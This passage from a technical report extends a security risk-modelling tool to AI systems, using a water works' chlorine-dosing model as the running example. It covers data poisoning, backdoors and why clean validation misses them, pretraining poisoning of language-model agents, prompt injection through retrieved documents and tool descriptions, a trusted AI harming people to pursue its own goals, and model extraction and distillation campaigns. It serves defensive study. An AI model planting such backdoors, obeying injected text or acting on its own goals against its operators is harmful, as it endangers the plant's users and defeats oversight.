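Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also divide an attacker's ability to affect an asset's integrity into four capabilities: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing the asset indirectly, and contributing data without being able to read the rest. In one of their examples, a dataset combines a source that the attacker controls with one that the attacker cannot see. The attacker can make only limited changes to the first source, because they have to get past a human inspector, and can only contribute data to the combined dataset. This may still be enough to poison a model.

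Spyderisk has a single integrity attribute for each data asset. If the analyst draws the training set as one asset, the model can't distinguish an outsider who can add ten records from an intruder who can rewrite them all. With a "part of" relationship, the analyst could draw each source separately, and a new threat could carry a loss of integrity from one source to the whole set at a lower likelihood. The expert would have to choose how much lower, and the right value depends on the machine-learning model and the attack.

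The direction of each relationship also matters. Training normally only needs to read the stored data, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend denying it write permission. An analyst can record this limit by drawing a "reads" link and no "updates" link.

### Models from outside and models on devices

Few organisations now build a whole AI system themselves. Many take a model that another organisation has pretrained on a large dataset and adapt it with their own records. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the buyer often knows little or nothing about how the supplier trained the model, and they ask security teams to state and justify their assumptions about each such component.

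Spyderisk can already represent these assumptions through trustworthiness levels, which can reflect what happened to an asset before it entered the system. An analyst can, for example, lower the authenticity of parameters from an unknown supplier. This requires a "derived from" relationship but no new class, so that a hidden fault in the original can affect every model adapted from it. Software libraries also need attention, because Foundjem and colleagues found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around certain machine-learning libraries and model-sharing sites, without effective ways to track problems and pass on fixes.

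Now suppose the water utility puts a copy of its dosing model on a small computer in a roadside kiosk, to top up the chlorine halfway along a water main. This computer is an edge device, which runs the model close to the equipment instead of on a central server. It doesn't need a new asset class either, because Spyderisk already has threats for stolen devices and for equipment in unlocked places. But the analyst should draw one set of parameters stored in two places, rather than two unrelated sets, because a thief who reads the parameters in the kiosk can test misleading inputs at home and then use them against the main plant. Showing each stored copy also lets the analyst represent a kiosk that misses an update and keeps using last month's model.

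Collecting data on a device gives attackers further openings. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the example of a camera that stores pictures locally before sending them to a server. An attacker could tamper with the camera's software, the stored pictures or the network connection. Spyderisk already covers similar threats. The attacker could also change the scene in front of the lens. To represent that, the expert would need an "observes" relationship between a sensor and a physical space.

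### Retrieval stores and agents

The knowledge base needs more additions for language models than for the dosing model, because language models can treat the text they receive as instructions. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a 2025 thesis from the University of Tartu, uses 45 sources to define 13 classes of attack on such systems, with 24 variants.

Suppose the utility installs a maintenance assistant. It searches a retrieval store of manuals and old work orders, and adds the passages it finds to the operator's question before a language model answers. It is also an agent, which means it can act through tools. It can query the data store, book a technician and change alarm limits, using credentials an engineer gave it.

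The language model qualifies as a subtype of model because, unlike a model that only does arithmetic on sensor readings, it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the input acts as an unwanted instruction. The retrieval store can remain an ordinary database, but its documents need a "part of" relationship to the assistant's input, as do the assistant's tool descriptions and the results the tools return. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that someone who can rewrite a tool's description can hijack the model's behaviour by adding text to its input, even if they can't see the operator's question. If one agent's output becomes another's input, prompt injection can spread between them.

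Surridge and colleagues discuss whether to model a password as a control or as an asset. A password that is only a control has no confidentiality to lose, so the expert has to compress a whole phishing attack into one threat. Modelling it as an asset allows a leak to be one step in a longer path. This suits agents, because an attacker might obtain the assistant's credentials through a document, a tool or another agent, and the expert would otherwise need a separate threat for each route. The attacker may also persuade the assistant to use its credentials without leaking them, so the agent needs a "uses" relationship to its credentials as well as to each tool.

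The assistant also needs attributes that software processes lack. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) compares AI systems to human insiders, who have legitimate access and vary in trustworthiness, and argues for a machine equivalent of personnel security. Spyderisk already gives people the attributes astuteness and benevolence, and both would be useful for the assistant. Astuteness is relevant because an attacker's instructions in an old work order are much like a phishing email. Benevolence is relevant to another case that *I'm Sorry Dave* considers, in which a trusted AI system causes harm to achieve its own goals.

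It is better to keep the agent as a process and copy the two attributes, because making it a subtype of person would wrongly give it controls such as an ID card and a staff screening check. The levels of the two attributes would be hard to set. Spyderisk assumes by default that users are benevolent but not necessarily astute. That may be a reasonable starting point for an agent that reads text from strangers, but an expert would need evidence from tests of the particular agent to go much further.

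### Filling the system model from an inventory

Drawing all this by hand takes time, and the analyst may not know which data a supplier used. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, can provide some of this information. Two common formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, added component types for machine-learning models and data in version 1.5 (2023). SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 (2024).

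Several fields in CycloneDX and SPDX correspond closely to Senior and Taylor's types. A model's entry in CycloneDX can name its datasets and its input and output formats. SPDX has "trainedOn" and "testedOn" relationships, a field for hyperparameters, and another for the sensors that collected a dataset, including their calibration. Both formats can record a supplier and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if someone alters the file. A script could read these entries and use Spyderisk's programming interface to add the model, its training data and the link between them.

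The AI-specific fields are optional, however, and a supplier may leave them blank. CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0 also lack standard fields for much of what a risk calculation needs:

- which accounts and programs can change the training data
- how many queries a user of the endpoint may make
- which physical equipment acts on the predictions
- how much harm a wrong prediction could do

CycloneDX handles services better. It can record an endpoint's address, whether users have to log in, and what data flows in and out. It can also record a dataset's owner, but the owner may not be the only one who can edit it.

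Each nightly retraining produces a new set of parameters with a new hash. The arrangement of assets stays the same, so the system model remains valid, but an old bill of materials can no longer confirm that the right file is in use. A matching hash also does not show that the training data was clean.

Other tools could fill some of the gaps. MulVAL already imports facts from network scanners and vulnerability databases. Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, build a graph of assets from the records of cloud services, identity systems and security products. Fixed rules create some of the links, and shared identifiers such as email addresses connect records from different suppliers. A language model proposes further links, which the system checks against the data. They tested how their risk scores behaved on 131,625 resources of 178 types, but did not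 measure how many links were correct. A wrong link could be serious in Spyderisk because it might create a false path or hide a real one.

A script would also have to match the "dose-model" in a bill of materials to the program a scanner found on a particular server. Someone who knows the plant would still need to check the result and add the link to the pump.

### The types for the water works

The table below summarises these choices for the water works, including the kiosk and the maintenance assistant. Accuracy comes from Senior and Taylor, while astuteness and benevolence are existing human attributes that would also be applied to the assistant. Every data asset would also gain a fairness attribute, and every process would gain a fair processing attribute, but the table omits both because they matter little at this plant. "None" means the inherited attributes are enough.

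| Asset | Parent type | Key relationships | New attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data | Trains the algorithm; includes river readings and labels | Accuracy |
| Labels | Data | Part of the training data; derived from outlet readings | Accuracy |
| Testing data | Data | Tests each new model | Accuracy |
| Validation data | Data | Guides the choice of hyperparameters | Accuracy |
| Hyperparameters | Data | Configure the training algorithm | None |
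| Training algorithm | Process | Reads training data; writes parameters; runs on the training server | None |
| Model parameters | Data | Read by the dosing model; stored at the plant and in the kiosk | Accuracy |
| Dosing model | Process | Reads inputs and parameters; writes predictions | None |
| Inputs | Data | Come from river sensors; feed the dosing model | Accuracy |
| Inference endpoint | Process | Passes inputs to the model; sends set-points to the controller | None |
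| Predictions | Data | Set the dose that the pump controller follows | Accuracy |
| Performance monitor | Process | Reads predictions and outlet readings; triggers retraining | None |
| Language model | Model | Reads the assistant's input; writes answers and tool requests | None |
| Maintenance assistant | Process | Uses the language model, tools and credentials | Astuteness, benevolence |
| Retrieved documents | Data | Part of the assistant's input; stored in a database | Accuracy |
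| Assistant's credentials | Data | Give access to the data store and alarm settings | None |

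## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Once the knowledge base has types for training data, labels and parameters, an expert can write threats against them. Attackers can corrupt a model in several ways, each of which needs different access. The table applies these attacks to the water works, where a model retrained every night sets the chlorine dose.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Asset harmed first | Consequence |
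|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate damage | Write access to a large share of the training records | Training data | Doses are worse on most days |
| Targeted error | Write access to records of one kind, such as those from floods | Training data | Doses are wrong in floods and right otherwise |
| False labels | Control of whatever produces the labels, such as the outlet sensor | Labels | Doses are too high or too low, as the attacker prefers |
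| Backdoor | Write access to some records, and often a way to put the trigger into a later input | Training data | Doses are wrong only when the trigger is present |
| Altered parameters | Write access to the parameter file, at the plant or at a supplier | Model parameters | Any of the above |
| Malicious code in a model file | A place to publish or replace the file | The computer that loads it | The attacker controls that computer |

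Indiscriminate damage depends on how large a share of the data the attacker can spoil. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones that had the same design, amount of text and training schedule. They measured the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training text, the damage roughly follows a power law:

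Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and the exponent a vary with the model's size and the stage of training. In theory, a should normally be 2 if the model responds smoothly to the poison, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so an expert can't rely on that rule. But the damage still falls as the poisoned share falls, and an attacker who can alter only a few records in a million probably does little harm this way.

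A targeted error needs fewer changes. The attacker might lower the recorded doses only on flood days, when the river carries a lot of organic matter. The new model would do well on most test records, but engineers could find the problem by checking flood days separately. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker picks the trigger and the engineers don't know what it is.

Threat lists often mix data poisoning and model tampering with the routes they arrive by. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) puts tainted open-source models under poisoning and compromised pretrained models under supply chain, although a single download could be both. A knowledge base that calculates likelihoods should keep routes and effects in separate entries, or the analyst may be shown the same problem twice.

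### The four-threat chain

Senior and Taylor encode the spread of bad training data as four separate threats, which Spyderisk links into a chain.

| Threat | Cause | Effect | At the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data loses integrity | Training algorithm loses reliability | The nightly run learns from wrong doses |
| 2 | Training algorithm loses reliability | Model parameters lose integrity | The run writes a bad parameter file |
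| 3 | Model parameters lose integrity | Model loses reliability | The dosing model loads the file and miscalculates |
| 4 | Model loses reliability | Predictions lose accuracy | The set-points are too low |

Threat 1 follows the older rule that incorrect input causes errors in a process, even when nobody has touched the training program. In threat 2, the error passes into a file that remains after the nightly run. MITRE accordingly lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among the ways attackers keep a foothold after defenders restart machines or change passwords. In threat 3, the error spreads from the training server to the endpoint, and in threat 4, the faulty program gives the pump controller a wrong number.

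Threats 1 and 2 have a side effect when models share a training program. Suppose the water works used one program to train both the dosing model and a model that predicts electricity use. A corrupted dosing record would make the program unreliable, and Spyderisk would then probably treat both models' parameter files as corrupt. The analyst can avoid this by drawing a separate training algorithm for each model.

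The chain includes one control, model validation, which prevents inaccurate predictions if it detects the bad parameters. The water works already does this by testing each new model against the previous day's every night. In the encoding for this plant, the control fits best on threat 3, since a bad parameter file does no harm while it stays on the training server.

This check works only if the testing data is sound. The training server draws training and testing records from the same store, so an intruder who lowers every label there by a third also lowers the labels used in the test. The poisoned model would then score better than yesterday's good one, and the server would deploy it. The expert therefore needs a second version of threat 3 that validation cannot block and that requires two causes, corrupted parameters and corrupted testing data.

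### Accident or attack

Senior and Taylor's chain starts the same way whether the training data becomes wrong by accident or through malice. Spyderisk could distinguish the two, since an accident doesn't undermine authenticity, but the chain uses only integrity. It therefore covers deliberate poisoning, but after the first link it doesn't distinguish an intruder's tampering from errors caused by a failing disk.

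There is a good case for using one chain. The events that corrupt the data remain separate threats, so the analyst can still see whether an intruder or a failing disk was responsible, and their effects can be identical. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that learn a water-treatment plant's normal operation and raise an alarm at anything unusual. If recordings of past attacks get into the "normal" training data, a detector may learn to accept them. An intruder could put them there, but so could an engineer who merges two exports carelessly or records the wrong start time for an attack.

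Validation is a good control against crude accidents, but an attacker can design poisoned data to get past it. Suppose that about once a year a faulty software update at the water works mixes up the units in stored records (Medium likelihood), and that an intruder might alter the records at some point in the system's lifetime (Low). The expert decides that validation caps the likelihood at Very low, which may be fair for unit errors, but the intruder's poisoned data passes the check.

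| | No validation | Validation, one chain | Validation, separate chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses after a unit error | Medium | Very low | Very low |
| Wrong doses after an attack | Low | Very low | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Risk level if the impact is High | High | Low | Medium |

With one chain, the utility would see a risk rated Low that should be Medium, and might decide that it had done enough. A second chain that starts from loss of authenticity would correct the rating but require a few more entries.

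### Why a clean test misses a backdoor

The separate chain matters most for backdoors. In the earlier toy model, the dose was the organic-matter reading times one parameter, w. Now add a second input, t, which is 1 when the flow meter sends a status code that it never normally uses, and 0 otherwise:

dose = w × reading + v × t

The three clean records have readings of 1, 2 and 3, matching doses, and t = 0. The attacker adds one record with a reading of 2, a dose of 1 and t = 1. Least squares fits all four records exactly with w = 1 and v = −1. In a clean test t is always 0, so v has no effect and the model gets a perfect score. When the status code appears, the dose drops by 1 milligram per litre, and water with a reading of 1 gets no chlorine.

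More clean data would not help. A million further clean records would leave v at −1, because none of them contains the code. Real training procedures often penalise large parameters, which weakens the effect of a single record. If the penalty is λ × v² and the clean records hold w at 1, then n copies of the poisoned record give:

v = −n / (n + λ)

With λ = 10, one copy gives about −0.09 and 90 copies give −0.9. The strength of this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned records, not the number of clean ones, as long as the engineers keep λ fixed as the dataset grows. Neural networks are much more complicated, but several experiments have found a similar pattern.

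Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, studied backdoors in models that forecast traffic, electricity use and weather. These models resemble the dosing model more than text or image models do. They measured the implanted effect, which is the attack's success with the trigger minus its success without it. For one published attack, this effect averaged 0.644 out of a possible 1 across five datasets and six model designs. Ordinary forecasts stayed largely accurate, so validation might not have revealed the problem. They also prove that, for models that minimise squared error, the values the attacker plants after the trigger must differ on average from what would naturally have followed, so the poison leaves traces in the data.

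Testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the classifier mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

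The toy model shows how clean data can strengthen a backdoor. If the poisoned record is the only one, training cannot separate the effect of the reading from the effect of the status code. A slight penalty on both parameters gives w = 0.4 and v = 0.2, so the model is wrong everywhere and the code makes little difference. Adding the clean records raises w to 1, which forces v down to −1. Clarke and colleagues offer a similar regression model as a possible explanation for their results.

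### How many poisoned examples are enough

Earlier research on language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

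The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

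Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack and included those later stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program.

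When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest for 13.1%. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced this to 1.4%, in a single training run. That is ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed, although the documents were shorter, so the amount of poisoned text was similar. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, and 250 is not a general constant.

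Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 runs in which the attacker tried to make a 4-billion-parameter agent use its tools in hidden ways. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as a working backdoor, even where the poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so they are weaker evidence about very large datasets.

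The best evidence from industrial equipment concerns attack detectors. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 kinds of detector on data from the normal operation of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They then added recordings of attacks to the training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its original size. They scored each detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that processes sequences of readings, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 with 1% attack data added. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, started at 0.813 and lost at most 0.045 in any condition tested.

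The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether the contamination was 1% or 10%, and no single contamination threshold in the knowledge base would suit both detectors. The kind of contamination mattered too, since adding modest random errors to normal records had little effect. The results come from one dataset and may not apply to a dosing model, which has a different job from a detector. The experiment also used clean data to set each detector's alarm threshold, so a plant that draws all its data from one store could do worse.

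### What a yes-or-no consequence leaves out

Spyderisk cannot represent any of these amounts. Surridge and colleagues model each unwanted behaviour of an asset as something that either occurs or does not, so training data has either lost its integrity or kept it. The likelihood level is the probability of that loss, not the number of wrong records.

Altering one dose lowered w by about a third in the original three-record example, but would lower it by only 0.3% with 100 copies of each record. Spyderisk would report the same loss of integrity in both cases and follow the same chain from it to inaccurate predictions.

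The missing amount also hides a difference between plants that record data at different rates. Suppose the water works stores one record a minute and trains on the last 90 days, which makes 129,600 records. An intruder with write access for one day could alter 1,440 of them, or 1.1%. At a plant that stored one record an hour, the same access would also cover 1.1% of the data, but only 24 records. Indiscriminate damage depends on the share of records altered, so the two plants are about equally exposed to it. A backdoor depends more on the number of altered records, so the plant with a record every minute is probably much more exposed to that attack.

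The number of altered readings can understate how much of a forecasting model's training data is affected, because the training examples overlap. Obioma and colleagues point out that the same reading can be part of the history in one example and part of the answer in another. With a history of 12 steps and a forecast of 12 steps, a single altered reading appears in 24 training examples.

The expert could capture much of this without adding a scale of amounts. Someone with an "updates" relationship to the training data can rewrite it, and so could cause either kind of harm. Someone with only a "contributes to" relationship could plant a backdoor but could seldom spoil most of the data. This approach would sometimes be too cautious, since a contributor who can add only ten records would still appear as a backdoor threat. The analyst could lower the likelihood of that threat if tests of the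 model justified it.

### A separate entry for backdoors

A backdoor does its harm in two stages, which may be months apart, so it needs two threats.

| | Planting the backdoor | Activating it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pattern | Training data, the algorithm it trains, and the parameters the algorithm writes | Parameters, the model that reads them, its input and its predictions |
| Causes | Training data loses authenticity | Parameters have lost authenticity, and the attacker can put the trigger into an input |
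| Consequence | Parameters lose authenticity | Predictions lose authenticity |
| Does validation on clean data block it? | No | No |

Loss of authenticity is the right consequence for the predictions because the attacker has chosen their values. An older entry already uses it for a forged set-point, so the expert doesn't need a new attribute. The same activation threat also applies if someone replaces the parameter file directly.

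Activation requires both causes, so its likelihood is the lower of the two. If planting is Low and forging a message from the flow meter is Medium, activation is Low. But the attacker may not need to forge anything. The file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger could appear in a user's ordinary request. At the water works, the trigger could be a cold river and a high flow on the same day.

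The expert should add a version of the activation threat for such natural triggers, whose only cause is the parameters' loss of authenticity. This version is as likely as planting, so it is never less likely than the version with a forged input, which becomes redundant in the calculation. The forged-input version is still worth keeping because it shows the analyst one way the attacker could choose when to attack.

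### Models from outside the plant

A utility that downloads a pretrained model also takes on the risks of the model's training data, which the utility has never held. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. The dataset is a list of web addresses, so the attacker can buy expired addresses and put different images there.

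Adapting the model with clean records may not remove a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data. It also did not show in general benchmarks, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after the first stage, against 58.3% for a clean model. The "derived from" relationship therefore needs a threat that carries any loss of authenticity from the supplier's parameters to the adapted ones, where it can enable the activation threat.

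Public reports of such attacks are fairly rare. Huwyler classified 133 AI incidents reported between May and November 2025 and put seven in the supply chain category. The true number may be higher, since victims may not notice a successful backdoor.

In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models containing hidden code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The model files used pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file. If the hidden code ran when someone loaded either model, it would open a connection through which the attacker could control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the models, partly because the files were compressed in an unusual way. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a trial of the technique than an active attack.

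For a knowledge base, a model file that runs an attacker's code is closer to a malicious email attachment than to data poisoning. It harms the computer first, and the model may still predict well. The expert needs to add only one threat, which starts when a program loads an untrustworthy model file, and can use the older entries to trace what the intruder does next. Altered parameters still need the backdoor entry, because a scanner has no code to find in a file that contains only numbers.

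## Model extraction and leakage of training data

Some attackers want to copy a model rather than change it. Spyderisk already covers the most obvious method, which is to break into a server and take the parameter file. If the water works encrypted the file, patched the servers and blocked every path an intruder could use, Spyderisk would rate the theft of the parameters as very unlikely. But anyone who can send readings to the inference endpoint and get doses back could still work out the parameters, or something close to them, from those doses.

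Model extraction uses only the answers that a model's endpoint was designed to give. The attacker doesn't need to compromise any computer, so the older theft threats don't apply. Senior and Taylor mention models that expose personal information as one kind of link between AI and privacy, but their first AI threats concern accuracy and fairness. An expert would have to write the entries for extraction and for leaks of training data.

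### From queries to a copy

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction from language models into four stages, which also fit a dosing model. The attacker chooses queries, sends them and records the answers, trains a copy on the query-answer pairs, and tests the copy.

For a very simple model, the attacker can replace training with algebra. Suppose the water works calculates the dose like this:

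dose = w × organic matter + u × temperature + c

The attacker doesn't know w, u or c, but can find all three by sending invented readings:

| Organic matter (mg/l) | Temperature (°C) | Dose returned (mg/l) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | c = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | w = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.9 | u = (0.9 − 0.5) / 20 = 0.02 |

Rounding the answers to one decimal place would not have helped the utility here, because it would have hidden the effect of a one-degree change but not that of the 20-degree change the attacker used.

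Real models usually have far more parameters, and the attacker may not know the formula, so attackers usually train a new model on the recorded queries and answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that attackers need fewer queries if they ask about cases where the current copy is uncertain. Its experiments allowed 500 queries and measured the copy's fidelity, or agreement with the original, using R², which equals 1 when the answers match perfectly.

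An intruder at the water works might not need to send any queries. Bitton and colleagues list access to a model's predictions separately from the ability to query it. If the endpoint calculates a dose every minute, someone who can read both the inputs and the set-points on the plant network collects 500 pairs in 8 hours and 20 minutes. Spyderisk can already represent this eavesdropping as a loss of confidentiality for the inputs and predictions, but it needs a new threat that connects that loss to the parameters.

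The eavesdropper's copy would be reliable only in the conditions recorded. If the river was calm all day, the copy might be useless in a flood. A copy that matched the dosing model on 360 days and failed on five flood days would still agree with it 98.6% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, warns that a copy can score well on ordinary data and still miss whole branches of a decision tree, so it favours also testing copies on inputs from across the whole possible range.

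### How much each answer gives away

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what the endpoint returns. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the model's confidence in each possible answer from those who receive only its decision. A dosing endpoint has to return a number, which generally reveals more than a decision alone.

Suppose the endpoint in the example returned only a yes-or-no alarm for doses above 3 mg/l. The attacker could fix the temperature at 0 and find the organic-matter reading at which the alarm starts by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Ten queries would narrow a range of 10 mg/l to about 0.01 mg/l. Ten more at 20 degrees would give a second point, and a straight line through the two points would give the threshold at any temperature. The attack would take 20 queries instead of three, and the copy would predict alarms but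 not doses.

Explanations can make a model easier to extract. An operator might reasonably want the screen to show why the model chose a dose. For organic matter of 1 and a temperature of 20, it could show that the base dose contributed 0.5, organic matter 1.0 and temperature 0.4. Anyone who saw this could calculate all three parameters from a single answer. *SoK* adds that some explanation methods run the model many times to answer one request, so a study that counts only requests can understate the computation an attack requires from the server.

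Generated text is harder to compare numerically because an answer may be one word or a page of reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on models that return only text. The main target had 70 billion parameters, and the copy started as an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. They allowed 1,000 queries by default and also tried 100 and 10,000 with some of the attacks. The queries came from 12 public datasets, including chat logs, school mathematics and trivia, so the attacker needed no private data. Some attacks used these questions unchanged, and another generated follow-up questions.

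The attacks ranked differently depending on whether Liu and colleagues measured the copy's ability at the tasks or its agreement with the target. Their budgets don't show what building a model from scratch would require, because the copy was already a capable assistant before the attack began.

### Exact copies, working copies and rivals

An exact copy of a model has the same parameters as the original, while a functional copy gives the same answers but may have a different design. A company that trains a rival model on the original's outputs may need neither, since it only wants its own model to do the job well.

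Exact copies of large models are difficult to obtain through an endpoint, although *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites work from 2024 that recovered part of the parameters of commercial language models. Research on exact and near-exact recovery continues with *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), which deals with convolutional networks, often used for images, when the attacker doesn't know the network's architecture.

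An attacker who wants to harm the water works usually needs only a functional copy of the model, but the copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes. A model that predicted the right dose more often than the original would be less useful for working out how to fool the plant, even though it would be a better product. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between extraction as theft of intellectual property and extraction as a step towards another attack.

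The simplest encoding treats an exact or functional copy as a loss of confidentiality for the model parameters. This isn't strictly true of a functional copy, since the attacker may never learn any parameters. But the knowledge base already links this loss to whatever a thief could do with the model file, and most of that is also possible with a good functional copy. Training a rival model would harm the supplier's business, so it needs a separate entry, which a water utility could probably leave out of its assessment.

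### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest reported cases of model extraction involve competitors using distillation, in which engineers train a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". AI companies routinely distill their own models but object when competitors distill them without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported a further accusation of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much higher figures:

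| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Either Alibaba's activity grew very quickly or the June count missed much of it. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) supports the general accusation. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details look unreliable. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

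It is also unclear how much the student models improved. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant improvements in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no measurements.

Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, which is more useful than a final answer for training a student model. Anthropic normally hides or summarises this reasoning. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

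The number of accounts an attacker holds affects how a knowledge base should rate per-account query limits. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account might have stopped very little of this traffic. An analyst who draws one icon for all outside users cannot show that a single attacker holds thousands of the accounts, so the expert should not rate a per-account limit as completely effective.

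A water utility is more likely to be affected by such a campaign as a customer than as a target. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working credentials this way. If the utility's maintenance assistant ran on a similar service, alarm limits and passwords could end up in the training data of a model the utility had never heard of. The expert could cover this by adding a "forwards to" relationship between an endpoint and an outside service, and a threat to the confidentiality of the inputs.

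### What a model can reveal about its training data

A model can also leak information about the records it learned from. There are several such attacks, and they harm different assets:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Asset harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Personal data about one person | A patient attended an addiction clinic |
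| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole | Confidential business information | The water works often had to treat badly polluted water |
| Reconstruction | The contents of training records | The training records themselves | A patient received half the usual dose |

Huwyler places membership inference and model inversion (a form of reconstruction) under privacy, and model theft under intellectual property. This supports separate entries for the privacy attacks and model theft. However, the taxonomy also lists "Oracle/Extraction Attacks" under adversarial threats, so an expert who copied every item into a knowledge base would enter extraction twice.

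Membership inference works because models often fit their training records better than new ones. The attacker submits a record whose right answer they already know. If the model's error is unusually small, they infer that the record was probably in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, ten of whom were patients in the training data. The test flags 60% of the patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That gives six correct flags and about 50 false ones, so a flagged person has only about a one in nine chance of having been a patient in the training data. A test that almost never flagged the wrong person would be far more damaging, even if it found only one of the ten patients.

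An attacker can infer a property of the whole dataset by training many practice models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and looking for consistent differences in their answers. The attacker then checks which group the target's answers resemble. This can work without leaking any individual record. For example, an attacker might learn from a port's crane-scheduling model how much of the traffic comes from one shipping company.

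Reconstruction goes furthest. Imagine that a hospital fits the earlier one-parameter model to three children, so that the dose of a drug equals w times the child's weight in tens of kilograms. The children weigh 10, 20 and 30 kilograms. The attacker knows that the first two received doses of 1 and 2, and wants the third child's dose, y. Least squares gives:

w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×y) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = (5 + 3y) / 14

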